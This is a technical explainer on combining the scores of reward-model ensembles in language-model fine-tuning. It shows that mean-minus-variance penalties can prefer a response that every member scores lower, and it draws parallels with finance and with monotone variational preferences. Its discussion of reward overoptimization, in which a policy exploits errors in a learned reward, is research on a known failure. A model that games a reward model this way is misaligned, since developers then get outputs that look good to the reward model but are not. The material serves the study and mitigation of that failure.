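# Monotonicity failures of mean-minus-variance reward penalties

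## Reward-model ensembles and the penalties placed on their disagreement

A reward model is a learned function that gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt, as a stand-in for human judgement. Developers train language models to produce responses that score well. Any single reward model contains errors, and training tends to favour responses that it wrongly scores highly, so researchers often train several reward models for the same task and combine their scores. The set is called an ensemble, and each reward model in it is a member. A common rule takes the average of the members' scores and subtracts a multiple of their variance, which lowers the score of a response on which the members disagree. The rule is easy to state and takes little compute, but it can produce a monotonicity failure, in which it ranks one response above another that every member scores higher.

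### Training and optimizing against a reward model

Human annotators read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then take a pretrained language model, add a layer that returns a single number, and fit it to the marked pairs. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, set out the usual recipe, which relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It ties the probability of a preference to the difference between two scores:

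P(y₂ preferred to y₁ | x) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses and r is the reward model. If the two scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a chance of about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts r to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. These choices are noisy, since annotators typically agree with one another only 60 to 75% of the time, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023).

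There are two standard ways to put a reward model to work on a language model, which this literature calls the policy. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy alone: it draws several responses to a prompt, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. (The n in that name counts responses; everywhere else below, n is the number of reward models.) Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers rarely let the score act unchecked. They maximise

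E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the policy at the start, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the first has moved from the second. A larger β holds the policy closer to its starting point. The same divergence gives a rough gauge of how hard someone has optimized. For best-of-n with N responses it comes to about log N − (N − 1)/N, so even the 12,500 responses per prompt that Coste and colleagues drew amount to only some 8.4 units.

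Optimizing hard enough with either best-of-n or reinforcement learning produces overoptimization, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the quality it stands for declines. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized against the smaller models and measured the gold score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-n followed d(α − βd), where α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the KL coefficient). This curve rises until d reaches α/(2β), then falls. Under reinforcement learning the fitted curve was d(α − β log d), which also eventually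 falls. The set-up is still standard. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion.

Optimization moves the policy towards responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the error as decision-dependent, because changing the policy changes where the reward model has to extrapolate. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured the loss of accuracy. They divided responses from training runs into supported ones, in which every token was possible at its position given the reward model's training data, and unsupported ones.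 The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of comparisons with supported responses but only 58.10% of those with unsupported responses, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

A KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts from its starting point, but it penalizes all drift alike. Gao and colleagues found that it had much the same effect as stopping training early and did not measurably raise the gold score at a given distance from that point, though they warned that the result might depend on their training settings. A more useful signal would separate responses the reward model can score reliably from those it cannot.

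### Disagreement as a sign of uncertainty

Disagreement within an ensemble is one candidate for that signal. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with the same settings and varied only the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. The models should give similar scores where the training comparisons determine the right score, and their scores should spread out where the result depends on the seed instead. The spread therefore serves as a measure of how much the training data left undetermined.

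There is evidence that reward models diverge in this way. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, crossing five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. The models were about equally accurate on familiar data. At the largest of the three sizes, accuracy on a summarization task averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement further.

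*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating the uncertainty of reward models, describes ensembles as the predominant approach. Many ensembles now use fewer computing resources than five complete models. Some share one frozen language model and train only small scoring heads, while others train low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. Wide disagreement means that some members must be wrong, but close agreement does not establish low uncertainty, because the members may share an error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cautions that using different seeds or models does not guarantee different errors.

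### Four ways to combine the scores

The reward vector r = (r₁, …, rₙ) lists the scores that the n ensemble members give to one response. The mean of these scores is m, and their variance is s² = (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − m)². Four combined scores recur in the literature, and any of them can replace the single reward in best-of-n sampling or in the KL-penalised objective.

| Combined score | Formula |
|---|---|
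| Mean | m = (1/n) Σ rᵢ |
| Minimum | min(r₁, …, rₙ) |
| Variance-penalised | m − λs² |
| Lower confidence bound (LCB) | m − ks |

The mean offers little protection, since one member that greatly overrates a bad response can raise it alone. The minimum, which Coste and colleagues call worst-case optimization, is safe as long as at least one member does not overrate the response, but it ignores the other members' scores. The variance-penalised score, their "uncertainty-weighted optimization", is a compromise between the two. A single very high score raises both the mean and the variance, and λ sets how much the variance counts against the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation instead of the variance, with k equal to 1.

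Two details of these formulas make papers harder to compare. The standard deviation is in the same units as the scores and the variance is in squared units, so doubling every score doubles the LCB penalty and quadruples the variance penalty. The divisor also varies between papers. *RewardUQ* divides by n − 1 rather than n, which for five members makes the variance 25% larger and the standard deviation about 12% larger.

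The variance penalty is much older than language models. Harry Markowitz proposed in 1952 that investors weigh a portfolio's expected return against its variance, and the finance literature often writes the resulting score as the mean minus θ/2 times the variance, so that λ = θ/2. Offline reinforcement learning uses a related idea. There, an algorithm learns from a fixed record of past decisions and cannot try new ones. Actions that are rare in the record can look better than they are, so researchers subtract a penalty where data are sparse. This principle is called pessimism, and later authors usually cite Jin and colleagues (2021) for it. Coste and colleagues brought the variance penalty to the fine-tuning of language models and reported that it greatly reduced overoptimization. They trace their variance-weighted objective to work by Brantley, Wu, Yu and others between 2019 and 2021.

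Recent work still uses these penalties. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses the variance of ten reward heads in PPO. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) recommend the mean minus a multiple of the variance as the default for small ensembles. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a lower confidence bound to best-of-n sampling, but does not derive it from an ensemble's standard deviation. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the minimum over an ensemble.

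### Responses as acts, members as states

Choosing between responses with an ensemble resembles a standard problem in decision theory. In Leonard Savage's 1954 framework, a person chooses among acts without knowing which of several states of the world is the actual one, and each act has a consequence in each state. Here the acts are responses, and there is one state for each ensemble member. In state i, member i is the one that scores responses correctly, so the payoff of a response is the score member i gives it. Under this interpretation, the mean score is the expected payoff when all n states are equally probable, and the minimum score is the payoff in the worst state.

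Treating the members of an ensemble as Savage's states assumes that they cover every possibility and that exactly one of them is true. But the members are a few models produced by one training procedure, and they may well all be wrong. Hahami and colleagues treat them more loosely, as a small sample from a distribution of rewards that the response might deserve.

Response B unanimously dominates response A when every ensemble member scores B strictly higher than A. If each member is treated as a possible state, B has the higher reward in every state. A monotone score combines the member scores and never falls when one or more of them rise. If B unanimously dominates A, moving from A's reward vector to B's raises every entry, so a monotone score can never rank A above B.

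The mean and the minimum are both monotone. An invented example with five members shows what can happen otherwise.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 | Mean | Minimum | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| Response B | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.90 |

Every reward model in the ensemble scores B above A, but the variance-penalised score is higher for A (0.99 against 0.55) when λ is 0.5, the value that Coste and colleagues found best for best-of-n sampling. The lower confidence bound (LCB) score is higher for B when k is 0.5 (1.15 against 0.93) and higher for A when k is 1 (0.86 against 0.30).

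### The arbitrary offset

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores for the same prompt. Adding a constant C(x) to all of a reward model's scores for prompt x therefore changes neither its predicted preferences nor its fit to the data. Comparison training determines the difference between two responses' scores, but not where zero lies. With a single reward model, this doesn't matter, because the constant cancels when ranking responses to a prompt. In an ensemble, each member can have a different offset, which complicates every penalty on disagreement.

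Suppose that member 5 in the table had come out of training with all its scores for this prompt lower by 4. It would give A −2.8 and B 1.4, still a gap of 4.2, so the two versions of member 5 could not be distinguished by comparing responses to that prompt. B still dominates A, and its mean is still higher by exactly 1. But A now has the larger variance, 2.26 against 0.02, and with λ = 0.5 the variance-penalised scores become −0.93 for A and 1.19 for B. The penalised score therefore ranks B above A, and the monotonicity failure disappears. Unanimous dominance and the ranking by the mean do not depend on the offsets, but the other three scores do. Eisenstein and colleagues call the minimum meaningless when members have different offsets.

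The usual remedy is to set the zero point by convention. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small term to the training objective that pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same term and calls it a crucial step that practitioners often overlook, since offsets can produce large standard deviations unrelated to uncertainty. Gao and colleagues, who worked with single reward models, shifted each one so that the starting policy's average reward was zero. A single shift per model does not remove offsets that vary from prompt to prompt. Reward models that learn from labels on individual responses, such as ratings of factual accuracy, do not have this problem because the labels fix the zero point.

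## How mean minus variance can prefer a response that every model rates lower

A common zero point makes the members' scores comparable but does not prevent monotonicity failures, which come from the formula itself. As one member's score for a response rises further above the others, the mean rises in proportion to the gap and the variance rises with the square of the gap, so past a certain point the penalty grows faster than the mean.

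### One high score among five

Suppose an ensemble has five members and λ is 0.5. All five give response A a score of 0.9. Four give response B a score of 1, and the fifth gives it 4. Every member therefore scores B higher than A, four by 0.1 and the fifth by 3.1.

A has a mean of 0.9 and no variance, so its variance-penalised score is 0.9. B has a mean of (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 4)/5 = 1.6. Four of its scores are 0.6 below that mean and one is 2.4 above it, so the variance is (4 × 0.36 + 5.76)/5 = 1.44. The penalty is half the variance, or 0.72, so B's penalised score is 1.6 − 0.72 = 0.88, which ranks it below A by 0.02.

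B would have ranked first if the fifth member had given it a somewhat lower score. The table keeps B's other four scores at 1 and varies the fifth.

| Fifth member's score for B | Mean | Variance | Variance-penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.16 | 1.120 |
| 2.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 1.40 | 0.64 | 1.080 |
| 3.5 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 1.44 | 0.880 |
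| 6 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0.000 |

If the fifth score exceeds the other four by u, the last column equals 1 + 0.2u − 0.08u². This value rises until the fifth score reaches 2.25 and then falls. At 3.5 it is back to 1, the same as when all five members give a score of 1, and beyond 3.5 it is lower than every member's score. B ranks below A once the fifth score passes about 3.93. With a fifth score of 10, B would get −3.68, although no member scores it below 1.

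### The derivative and the domain of monotonicity

Write V for the variance-penalised score, m − λs². The variance is the mean of the squared scores minus the square of the mean, so a small rise in rᵢ changes m at the rate 1/n and s² at the rate (2/n)(rᵢ − m). Together these give

∂V/∂rᵢ = (1/n)(1 − 2λ(rᵢ − m)).

This derivative is member i's weight at that reward vector. The n weights always sum to 1 because deviations from the mean cancel out. A member that scores the response below the mean has a weight above 1/n, and one that scores it above the mean has a weight below 1/n. The penalty is meant to add caution in this way. But once a member's score exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2λ), its weight is negative, and any further rise in its score lowers V. For B, each of the first four members has a weight of 0.32 and the fifth has a weight of −0.28.

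The domain of monotonicity is the set of reward vectors at which no member has a negative weight:

rᵢ − m ≤ 1/(2λ) for every i.

The term comes from *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues, 2004), where the limit is written as 1/θ. With λ = 0.5, the limit is 1. The fifth score in the table reaches it at 2.25, which is 1 above the mean of 1.25.

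Only scores above the mean can break the limit, so the variance alone does not determine whether a response is inside the domain. The vector (1, 1, 1, 1, −2) has the same variance as B, 1.44, but it lies inside because its highest scores are only 0.6 above its mean. A very low score can put a vector outside the domain by lowering the mean until the other scores are too far above it. With five members and λ = 0.5, a single low score must be more than 5 below the other four to do this, while a single high score need only be more than 1.25 above them.

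### When a dominated response ranks first

Suppose that B unanimously dominates A. Comparing m − λs² for the two responses gives the exact condition for a monotonicity failure:

λ(s²_B − s²_A) > m_B − m_A.

In the example, the left side is 0.72 and the right side is 0.70. B always has the higher mean, so a failure can occur only if B also has the larger variance.

This condition needs both reward vectors. It is also possible to tell from B's vector alone whether any dominated response could outrank it. Let cᵢ be B's lead over A according to member i, so that every cᵢ is positive, and let gᵢ be the weight of member i at B. Expanding the squares gives an exact identity:

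V(B) − V(A) = Σ gᵢcᵢ + λ · Var(c),

where Var(c) is the variance of the leads. The last term is never negative, which is another way of stating that V is concave: a flat surface that touches V at B lies on or above V everywhere else. If B is inside the domain, none of the weights gᵢ is negative, and at least one is positive because they sum to 1. The first term is then positive too, and B outscores A. No dominated response can outscore a response inside the domain, and it makes no difference whether the dominated response is itself inside.

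Outside the domain, some member k has a negative weight. If that member's score falls by a small amount ε and every other score falls by a far smaller amount, the first term of the identity is roughly gₖε, which is negative, and the variance term is negligible because it shrinks with ε². The new vector is lower in every entry but has a higher V. For example, cutting B's fifth score from 4 to 3.9 and the others from 1 to 0.99 raises V from 0.88 to about 0.895. So every response outside the domain loses to some dominated reward vector, though a given set of candidates may not contain a response with such a vector. Many dominated responses still lose to B, such as one that every member scores at 0.8, which has a V of 0.8.

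Failures begin immediately beyond the boundary, and two members are enough to produce one. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows this with bets on a fair coin. One case, with λ = 0.5, compares payoffs of (1.3, −1) and (0.99, −1.01). The first bet pays more whichever way the coin lands, but its higher payoff is 1.15 above its mean, just past the limit of 1. It scores −0.51125, lower than the worse bet's −0.51. The difference is small because the example is so close to the boundary.

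There is also a ceiling on how well a dominated response can do. Replace B's fifth score with 2.25, the value at which V peaks. At that vector each of the first four members has a weight of 0.25 and the fifth has a weight of zero. By concavity, any vector a satisfies

V(a) ≤ 1.125 + 0.25(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄ − 4).

If B dominates a response a, then a's first four scores are below 1, so V(a) is below 1.125. Among the responses it dominates, B can therefore lose only to those with V between 0.88 and 1.125. *Semimartingale Theory of Monotone Mean–Variance Portfolio Allocation* (Černý, 2019) calls the function that assigns this ceiling to each option the monotone hull. It is the best mean–variance score an investor can reach by giving away a non-negative amount in each state, and it can replace the original score with a monotone one.

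A simpler test is to compare V(B) with the lowest score any member gives B. If V(B) is lower, B would lose to some response that every member rates below it. For example, a response that every member scores at the same number between the two has no variance, so its V equals that number, which is higher than V(B). Here V(B) is 0.88 and B's lowest score is 1, so a response scored 0.9 by every member would beat it. Distrust of the fifth member cannot explain this result, because discarding that member's scores would leave B with 1 and A with 0.9.

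The test misses milder cases. If B's fifth score is 3, its V is 1.08, which is above its lowest score, but B is still outside the domain. The vector (0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 2.2) is lower than B on every score but has a higher V, about 1.115.

### The same objection in finance

Maccheroni and colleagues used two prospects, f and g, to introduce the problem. The prospects pay different amounts in four equally likely states. Their investor has θ = 2, which means λ = 1. The middle row of the table is an addition to their example.

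| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Mean | Variance | Mean − variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| f less 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.25 | 1.15 |
| g | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2.75 | 2.1875 | 0.5625 |

The investor ranks f above g, even though g pays at least as much in every state. The two tie in the first three states, although Maccheroni and colleagues describe g as paying strictly more in every state. Subtracting 0.1 from f in every state makes g's dominance strict. This leaves the variance unchanged, so f's score falls by only 0.1 and f still ranks first. Any reduction smaller than 0.6875 would give the same ranking. The below-minimum test alone detects the problem, since g's score of 0.5625 is less than its worst payoff.

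Economists were arguing about this in the 1960s, when James Tobin and others were using means and variances to explain how people divide their wealth between cash and riskier assets. The insurance theorist Karl Borch objected in 1969, and *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility* (Johnstone and Lindley, 2013) reconstructs his argument. Suppose an investor is indifferent between two combinations of mean and variance. Borch gave formulas for two gambles that have exactly those means and variances, with the same odds and only one payoff that differs. The gamble with the higher payoff is better, even though the investor is supposed to be indifferent between them.

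Johnstone and Lindley illustrate this with two lottery tickets. One pays 25 or −5 with equal probability, and the other pays 45 or −5. Their means are 10 and 20, and their variances are 225 and 625. A variance-penalised score ranks the tickets equal at λ = 0.025 and ranks the worse ticket higher at any larger λ. Borch took his argument to prove that mean–variance indifference curves cannot exist. Johnstone and Lindley think this conclusion is too strong, because the argument shows only that nobody can sensibly be indifferent between every pair of options with those means and variances. Someone could still sensibly be indifferent between some of those pairs.

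Feldstein's *Mean-Variance Analysis in the Theory of Liquidity Preference and Portfolio Selection* (1969) criticised the method in the same journal issue as Borch. Tobin replied that the critics "owe us more than demonstrations that it rests on restrictive assumptions" and had to show what a more general approach could do. Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz quoted his reply in *Increasing Risk*, their own attempt to define risk better.

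David Baron answered Borch more directly in 1977. Expected-utility theory ranks options by the average of some utility function u(x) of the payoff. Without further assumptions, that average depends on the mean and variance alone only if u is quadratic. A cautious investor's quadratic utility, u(x) = 2ax − x², rises until x = a and then falls, so above a, more money makes the investor worse off. Borch's pairs always include a payoff above a, and the counterexamples disappear if such payoffs are ruled out. Johnstone and Lindley add that every possible payoff has to stay below a, whereas textbooks sometimes suggest that it's enough to keep the mean below it. The domain of monotonicity likewise restricts every member's score, although its limit, m + 1/(2λ), changes with the response's mean, m.

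Baron's defence works when an analyst can rule out extreme payoffs in advance. This is harder with reward models, because optimization searches for responses with unusually high scores.

Other ways of trading mean against spread have the same defect. Černý, Ruf and Schweizer (2026), in *Dynamically Optimal Portfolios for Monotone Mean–Variance Preferences*, give an example with the Sharpe ratio, the mean divided by the standard deviation. Equally likely payoffs of −0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 have a ratio of about 0.811. Doubling the best payoff to 2.4 lowers the ratio to 0.802. An investor who then gave away 0.9 from the best payoff, leaving 1.5, would raise the ratio to 0.816.

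### Penalty weight, ensemble size and units

In the running example, A outranks B only when λ exceeds 0.7/1.44, or about 0.486, so a value of 0.5 is just large enough. Other dominated responses can beat B at smaller values. B is inside the domain, where no dominated response can beat it, only when λ is at most 1/(2 × 2.4), or about 0.208. When λ is above about 0.417, B's combined score is lower than the lowest rating any model gives it.

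The number of members matters less than one might expect. Suppose that n − 1 members agree and one scores the response higher by u. V then differs from the common score by u/n − λu²(n − 1)/n². It peaks at u = n/(2λ(n − 1)) and falls below the common score once u exceeds twice that value. With λ = 0.5, the peak is at 2 for two members, 1.25 for five and 1.11 for ten, and it approaches 1 as the ensemble grows, so V starts to fall at a slightly smaller gap in a larger ensemble. But a single member can do less damage there. A gap of 3 puts V 0.12 below the common score with five members and only about 0.015 below it with a hundred. Adding members does not reduce the damage if the share giving high scores stays fixed, since two scores of 4 among ten members produce the same mean and variance as one among five.

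Dividing by n − 1 instead of n when computing the variance slightly strengthens the penalty. With five members, a nominal λ of 0.5 acts like 0.625, and the limit on a member's lead over the mean falls from 1 to 0.8.

Units matter much more. If a developer multiplies every score by c, the combined score becomes

cm − λc²s² = c(m − λc · s²),

which ranks responses as a penalty weight of λc would on the original scale. Doubling all the scores in the example has the same effect as raising λ to 1. Halving them has the same effect as lowering λ to 0.25, at which B beats A by 1.24 to 0.9 in the original units. The same relation holds in finance, where Černý and colleagues treat a change in risk aversion as a change in the units of wealth.

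The effect of λ therefore depends on the scale of the rewards. If five members' scores all lie between 0 and 1, they stay within the monotone domain at λ = 0.5, because no score can exceed the mean by more than 0.8. Scores between 1 and 20 can leave it at the same λ. To keep the ranking unchanged after multiplying rewards by c, a developer has to divide λ by c.

### Offsets between members

As in the earlier example, changing one member's zero point can make a failure disappear. If we lower all of the fifth member's scores in the running example by 3, that member still scores B 3.1 higher than A, and no member's ranking changes. B now receives 1 from every member, so its V is 1. A receives 0.9 from four members and −2.1 from the fifth, which gives it a mean of 0.3, a variance of 1.44 and a V of −0.42, so B ranks first.

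Offsets can also create failures. If the fifth member gives B 1.5 and A 0.9, with the other scores as before, B leads by 1.08 to 0.9 after the penalty. Adding 3 to all of the fifth member's scores puts A ahead by 0.78 to 0.72. In general, adding offsets to the members changes the difference in variance, s²_B − s²_A, by twice the covariance between those offsets and B's leads. A failure is therefore more likely when the members with high offsets favour B most.

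Offsets can account for much of the disagreement within an ensemble. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models independently on the same data with the same settings. The rewards are on a scale of 1 to 20. For each prompt in four groups of test data, they calculated the variance across the ten models of the accepted response's score, and the variance of the difference between the accepted and rejected responses' scores. Any offset that a model applies to both responses cancels in the difference.

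| Test data | Mean variance of the accepted response's score | Mean variance of the score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Chat, hard | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

Subtracting one response's reward from the other's reduced the variance in all four groups. It would have roughly doubled the variance if the models' errors on the two responses were unrelated and about equally large. On the reasoning prompts, almost all of the variance was common to both responses, so a penalty on raw variance would mostly reflect arbitrary differences in where the models set their zero. On the chat prompts, a good deal of disagreement remained after subtraction. The variance of the difference had a median of 1.38 but a mean of 2.37, because the models disagreed far more about some pairs of responses than others.

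A developer can cancel the offsets by subtracting each member's score for a reference response to the same prompt, but this does not prevent the failure. With A as the reference, A receives 0 from every member and B receives (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 3.1). B's mean is 0.7 and its variance is still 1.44, so its V is −0.02 and A, with a V of 0, ranks first.

### Selection and training outside the domain

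Best-of-n sampling uses only the ranking by V, so if A and B are the only candidates, a lead of 0.02 is enough for it to return A every time. With more candidates, the reversal between A and B may not affect the outcome. For example, if every member gives a third response C a score of 1.05, C has the highest V and best-of-n returns it. B does not dominate C, because four members score C higher. The failure changes the output only when another candidate dominates the winning response, and that other candidate must lie outside the domain.

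A policy-gradient method such as PPO compares the scores of sampled responses with an estimate of the average, so the size of the difference between scores matters, as does the KL coefficient β. The policy that maximises E[V] − β · KL gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(V(y)/β). Suppose the starting policy π₀ produces only A and B, each half the time. Coste and colleagues prevented overoptimization in PPO with a small coefficient, β = 0.01. With that coefficient, A's lead of only 0.02 is enough for the optimal policy to produce A about 88% of the time. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy produces A 55% of the time.

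A policy usually has many intermediate responses available, and outside the domain the objective can reward a decline in every member's score. At B, a small reduction in the fifth score raises V at a rate of 0.28, while a small reduction in any other member's score lowers it at a rate of 0.32. If the policy moves from B to responses scored (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 3), all five scores fall and the mean drops from 1.6 to 1.32, but V rises from 0.88 to about 0.967. The incentive to reduce the fifth score ends when it is no more than 1 above the mean. A policy that starts inside the domain also has no incentive to push a member's score past this limit. In practice, the objective therefore steers training away from any sampled response with one very high score.

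Maccheroni and colleagues calculated how much this can distort an optimizer's choice. Their investor, with θ = 10, divides wealth between a safe asset and a risky one whose return takes five possible values. When the highest gross return is 1.05, the investor borrows to hold 2.08 times their wealth in the risky asset. Raising that return to 1.10, with everything else unchanged, improves the asset but cuts the optimal holding to 1.36. The holding falls to 0.25 when the highest return is 1.50, and to 0.06 when it is 3. Under their monotone alternative, the holding falls to 1.84 and stays there.

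Something similar may happen in the training of language models, though the evidence is indirect. In the summarization experiments of *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024), adding an uncertainty penalty raised the gold score and lowered the score from the learned reward models. The paper suggests that the penalty may keep the policy away from unfamiliar outputs, whether good or bad. Lower learned rewards alone do not show a monotonicity failure, because any penalty on disagreement, even a monotone one, gives up some average reward. To detect a failure, an experimenter needs each member's scores for pairs of responses, to check whether every member gave the higher score to the response that the combined score ranked second.

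## The case for monotone preferences under ambiguity

Decision theorists have developed ways to be cautious about conflicting models without ever violating monotonicity. They reason that a penalty on disagreement expresses doubt about which ensemble member to believe. If every member scores B above A, then B is better whichever member is right, so this doubt is no reason to choose A. A cautious score may mark B down because the members disagree about how good it is, but not so far that B scores below A. Maccheroni and colleagues call this kind of monotonicity "one of the most compelling principles of economic rationality".

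### Ambiguity and the weights on the members

Economists separate risk, where people know the probabilities, from ambiguity, where they cannot settle on one set of probabilities or do not trust the set they have. Daniel Ellsberg illustrated the difference in 1961 with bets on coloured balls. Strzalecki (2007), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, describes a version with two urns of 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on within either urn, but they would rather bet on red from the known urn than on red from the unknown one. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn can explain these choices, because someone who thinks red has less than an even chance there must think black has more, and should want to bet on black from that urn.

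An ensemble raises a similar problem. Let qᵢ be the probability that member i is the one that scores responses correctly. Taking the mean score sets every qᵢ to 1/n, but training five reward models from five random seeds is no evidence that each has exactly a 20% chance of being right. A cautious developer can keep equal weights as a reference and also check how a response scores under other weights.

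### Variational preferences

A general rule for doing this comes from Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity Aversion, Robustness, and the Variational Representation of Preferences*. A variational preference gives a response with reward vector r the score

V(r) = min over q of { Σ qᵢrᵢ + c(q) },

where q ranges over all sets of weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. The cost c(q) is a convex function that is never negative and equals zero for at least one set of weights. In the original theorem, each payoff first passes through a utility function that captures attitudes to risk, while c captures attitudes to ambiguity. Here the members' scores take the place of utilities, so only c remains to be chosen.

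Strzalecki describes the minimum as a move by an opponent, "Nature". After someone has chosen an option, Nature picks the weights q that make the option's weighted average plus a penalty c(q) as low as possible. V stays close to the mean when the penalty for moving away from equal weights is large, and falls towards the option's lowest value as that penalty shrinks.

Maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, is the case in which the cost is zero for weights in some set C and infinite for all others. The score is then the lowest weighted average over C. This is the mean if C contains only the equal weights, and the minimum if C contains all possible weights. Suppose C contains every set of weights that gives each of five members at least 0.1. In the running example, four members score B at 1 and the fifth scores it at 4. The least favourable weights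 put 0.1 on the fifth member and a total of 0.9 on the others, so B gets 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3. Response A gets 0.9 under any weights, because all five members score it at 0.9.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2014), in *The Structure of Variational Preferences*, list five axioms that a ranking satisfies exactly when it has the variational form. Among them, weak order requires the ranking to be complete and transitive, with at least one option ranked above another. Continuity rules out sudden jumps when options change slightly. Monotonicity requires that an option at least as good as another in every state also be ranked at least as high overall.

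The other two axioms concern mixtures. Following Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann, the theorem lets an option yield a lottery with known odds in each state, so two options can be mixed in fixed proportions. The counterpart for language models is a policy that returns one response with probability α and another the rest of the time. Each member's average score for that policy is the same mixture of its scores for the two responses.

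Uncertainty aversion requires a mixture of two equally good options to be at least as good as either of them. If two members give one response scores of 0 and 2 and another response scores of 2 and 0, an even mixture of the two averages 1 under both members, which removes the disagreement. A constant is an option that gives the same reward in every state. Weak certainty independence requires that if two options are each mixed with the same constant in the same proportion, replacing that constant with another does not change which mixture is better.

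For reward vectors, weak certainty independence means that adding the same number to all the scores of both responses does not change their ranking, though multiplying all the scores may. Maxmin preferences satisfy a stronger axiom that also lets the mixing proportion change, so multiplying the scores by a positive number does not change the ranking either. Expected utility further requires that mixing both responses with any third option preserve the ranking. Changing the units of reward can change the ranking by mean minus variance. This dependence on units means the variance penalty cannot be a maxmin preference, but it does not rule out a variational one.

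The theorem takes monotonicity as an axiom, so it cannot prove that a score ought to be monotone. Some economists who study ambiguity also question the axiom. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023) object to comparing options state by state when each state pays out a lottery. They argue that this makes sense only if people learn the ambiguous state before the lottery is drawn. Their objection matters little for a choice between two single responses, because each member gives each response one number. It could matter when comparing whole policies, because they pick responses at random.

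### Why non-negative weights prevent failures

Suppose that every member scores B above A, and let δ be the smallest of their leads. For any non-negative weights q that sum to 1,

Σ qᵢbᵢ + c(q) ≥ Σ qᵢaᵢ + δ + c(q) ≥ V(a) + δ.

The first step holds because a weighted average of the leads cannot be lower than the smallest lead. The second holds because V(a) is the minimum of Σ qᵢaᵢ + c(q). Both steps hold for every q, including the one that determines B's score, so V(b) ≥ V(a) + δ. In the running example, every variational preference ranks B above A by at least 0.1, whatever its cost function. The members' zero points do not affect this guarantee, because unanimous dominance does not depend on them.

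A second consequence is that the score always lies between the minimum and the mean when equal weights carry no penalty, as in all the preferences discussed below. The score is at most the mean because equal weights are always available without penalty, and at least the minimum because no weighted average falls below it and the penalty is never negative. These preferences therefore cannot give B the 0.88 that mean-minus-variance gives it, since no member scores B below 1.

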